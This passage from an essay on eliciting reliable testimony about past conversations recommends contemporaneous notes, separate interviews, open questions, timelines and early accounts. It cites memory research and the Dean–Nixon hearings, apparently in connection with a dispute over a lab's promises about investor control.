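- **Notes from the interview or the same evening.** These are most useful if they include the candidate's questions. Investigators in one study that Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin describe left out 57 percent of their own remarks when taking notes. A recruiter's "yes, the board controls that" means much more if she had asked about the next ten years.
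- **Emails to a partner, parent or friend.** They show what a candidate understood before she had a dispute to win, though she may have tidied up the conversation for her reader.
- **Messages weighing rival offers.** "Google would pay more, but investors can't take this place over" would show both what she believed and that it affected her choice.

If no record exists, an interviewer should speak to former staff separately, preferably before they read each other's accounts. Wright and colleagues recommend asking witnesses whether they have discussed the event and, if they have, not treating their memories as independent. The interviewer should also ask former lab staff which articles, posts and court filings they have read.

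Interviewers should ask open questions first, as in a survey of a joining cohort, because these let the witness leave out what she doesn't remember. More specific prompts can then recover details she couldn't produce unaided, but they are more likely to suggest an answer, so the interviewer should record every prompt. Placing conversations on a timeline also helps. *Who said what and when* (Hope and Gabbert, 2019) describes three experiments in which people using a timeline reported more of the exact words and made fewer mistakes about their order than people recalling freely. In the two experiments that used an extended version of the timeline, they also correctly identified more of the speakers.

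For each important statement, the interviewer should ask whether the witness heard it, read it or worked it out, and why she thinks so. *Memory justifications provide valid indicators of retrieval accuracy across time* supports asking why. Memories that people could justify were more likely to be right, although the accuracy of justified answers fell from 99 percent after a short delay to 82 percent after a long one.

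Repeatedly pressing a witness for exact words is a mistake. When Senator Howard Baker did this to Dean, Dean at first admitted that he couldn't recall a phrase, but eventually insisted that he had told Nixon the matter was "contained", a word that appears nowhere in the transcript. Baker's questions exposed some of the weakness in Dean's memory, but Neisser thought they might also have made Dean more credible. Cross-examination at the Oakland trial could have had the same effect on anyone describing a meeting from 2017.

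The earliest account usually deserves the most attention. *The science of human memory versus the federal rules of evidence* (2026) describes a new scientific consensus that an eyewitness's first uncontaminated attempt to identify a suspect is the most reliable, partly because being tested alters the memory. Identifying a face is different from recalling a promise, but retelling can alter a story too. An interviewer should ask a former employee whom she first told about the promise, and when, and try to find that person.
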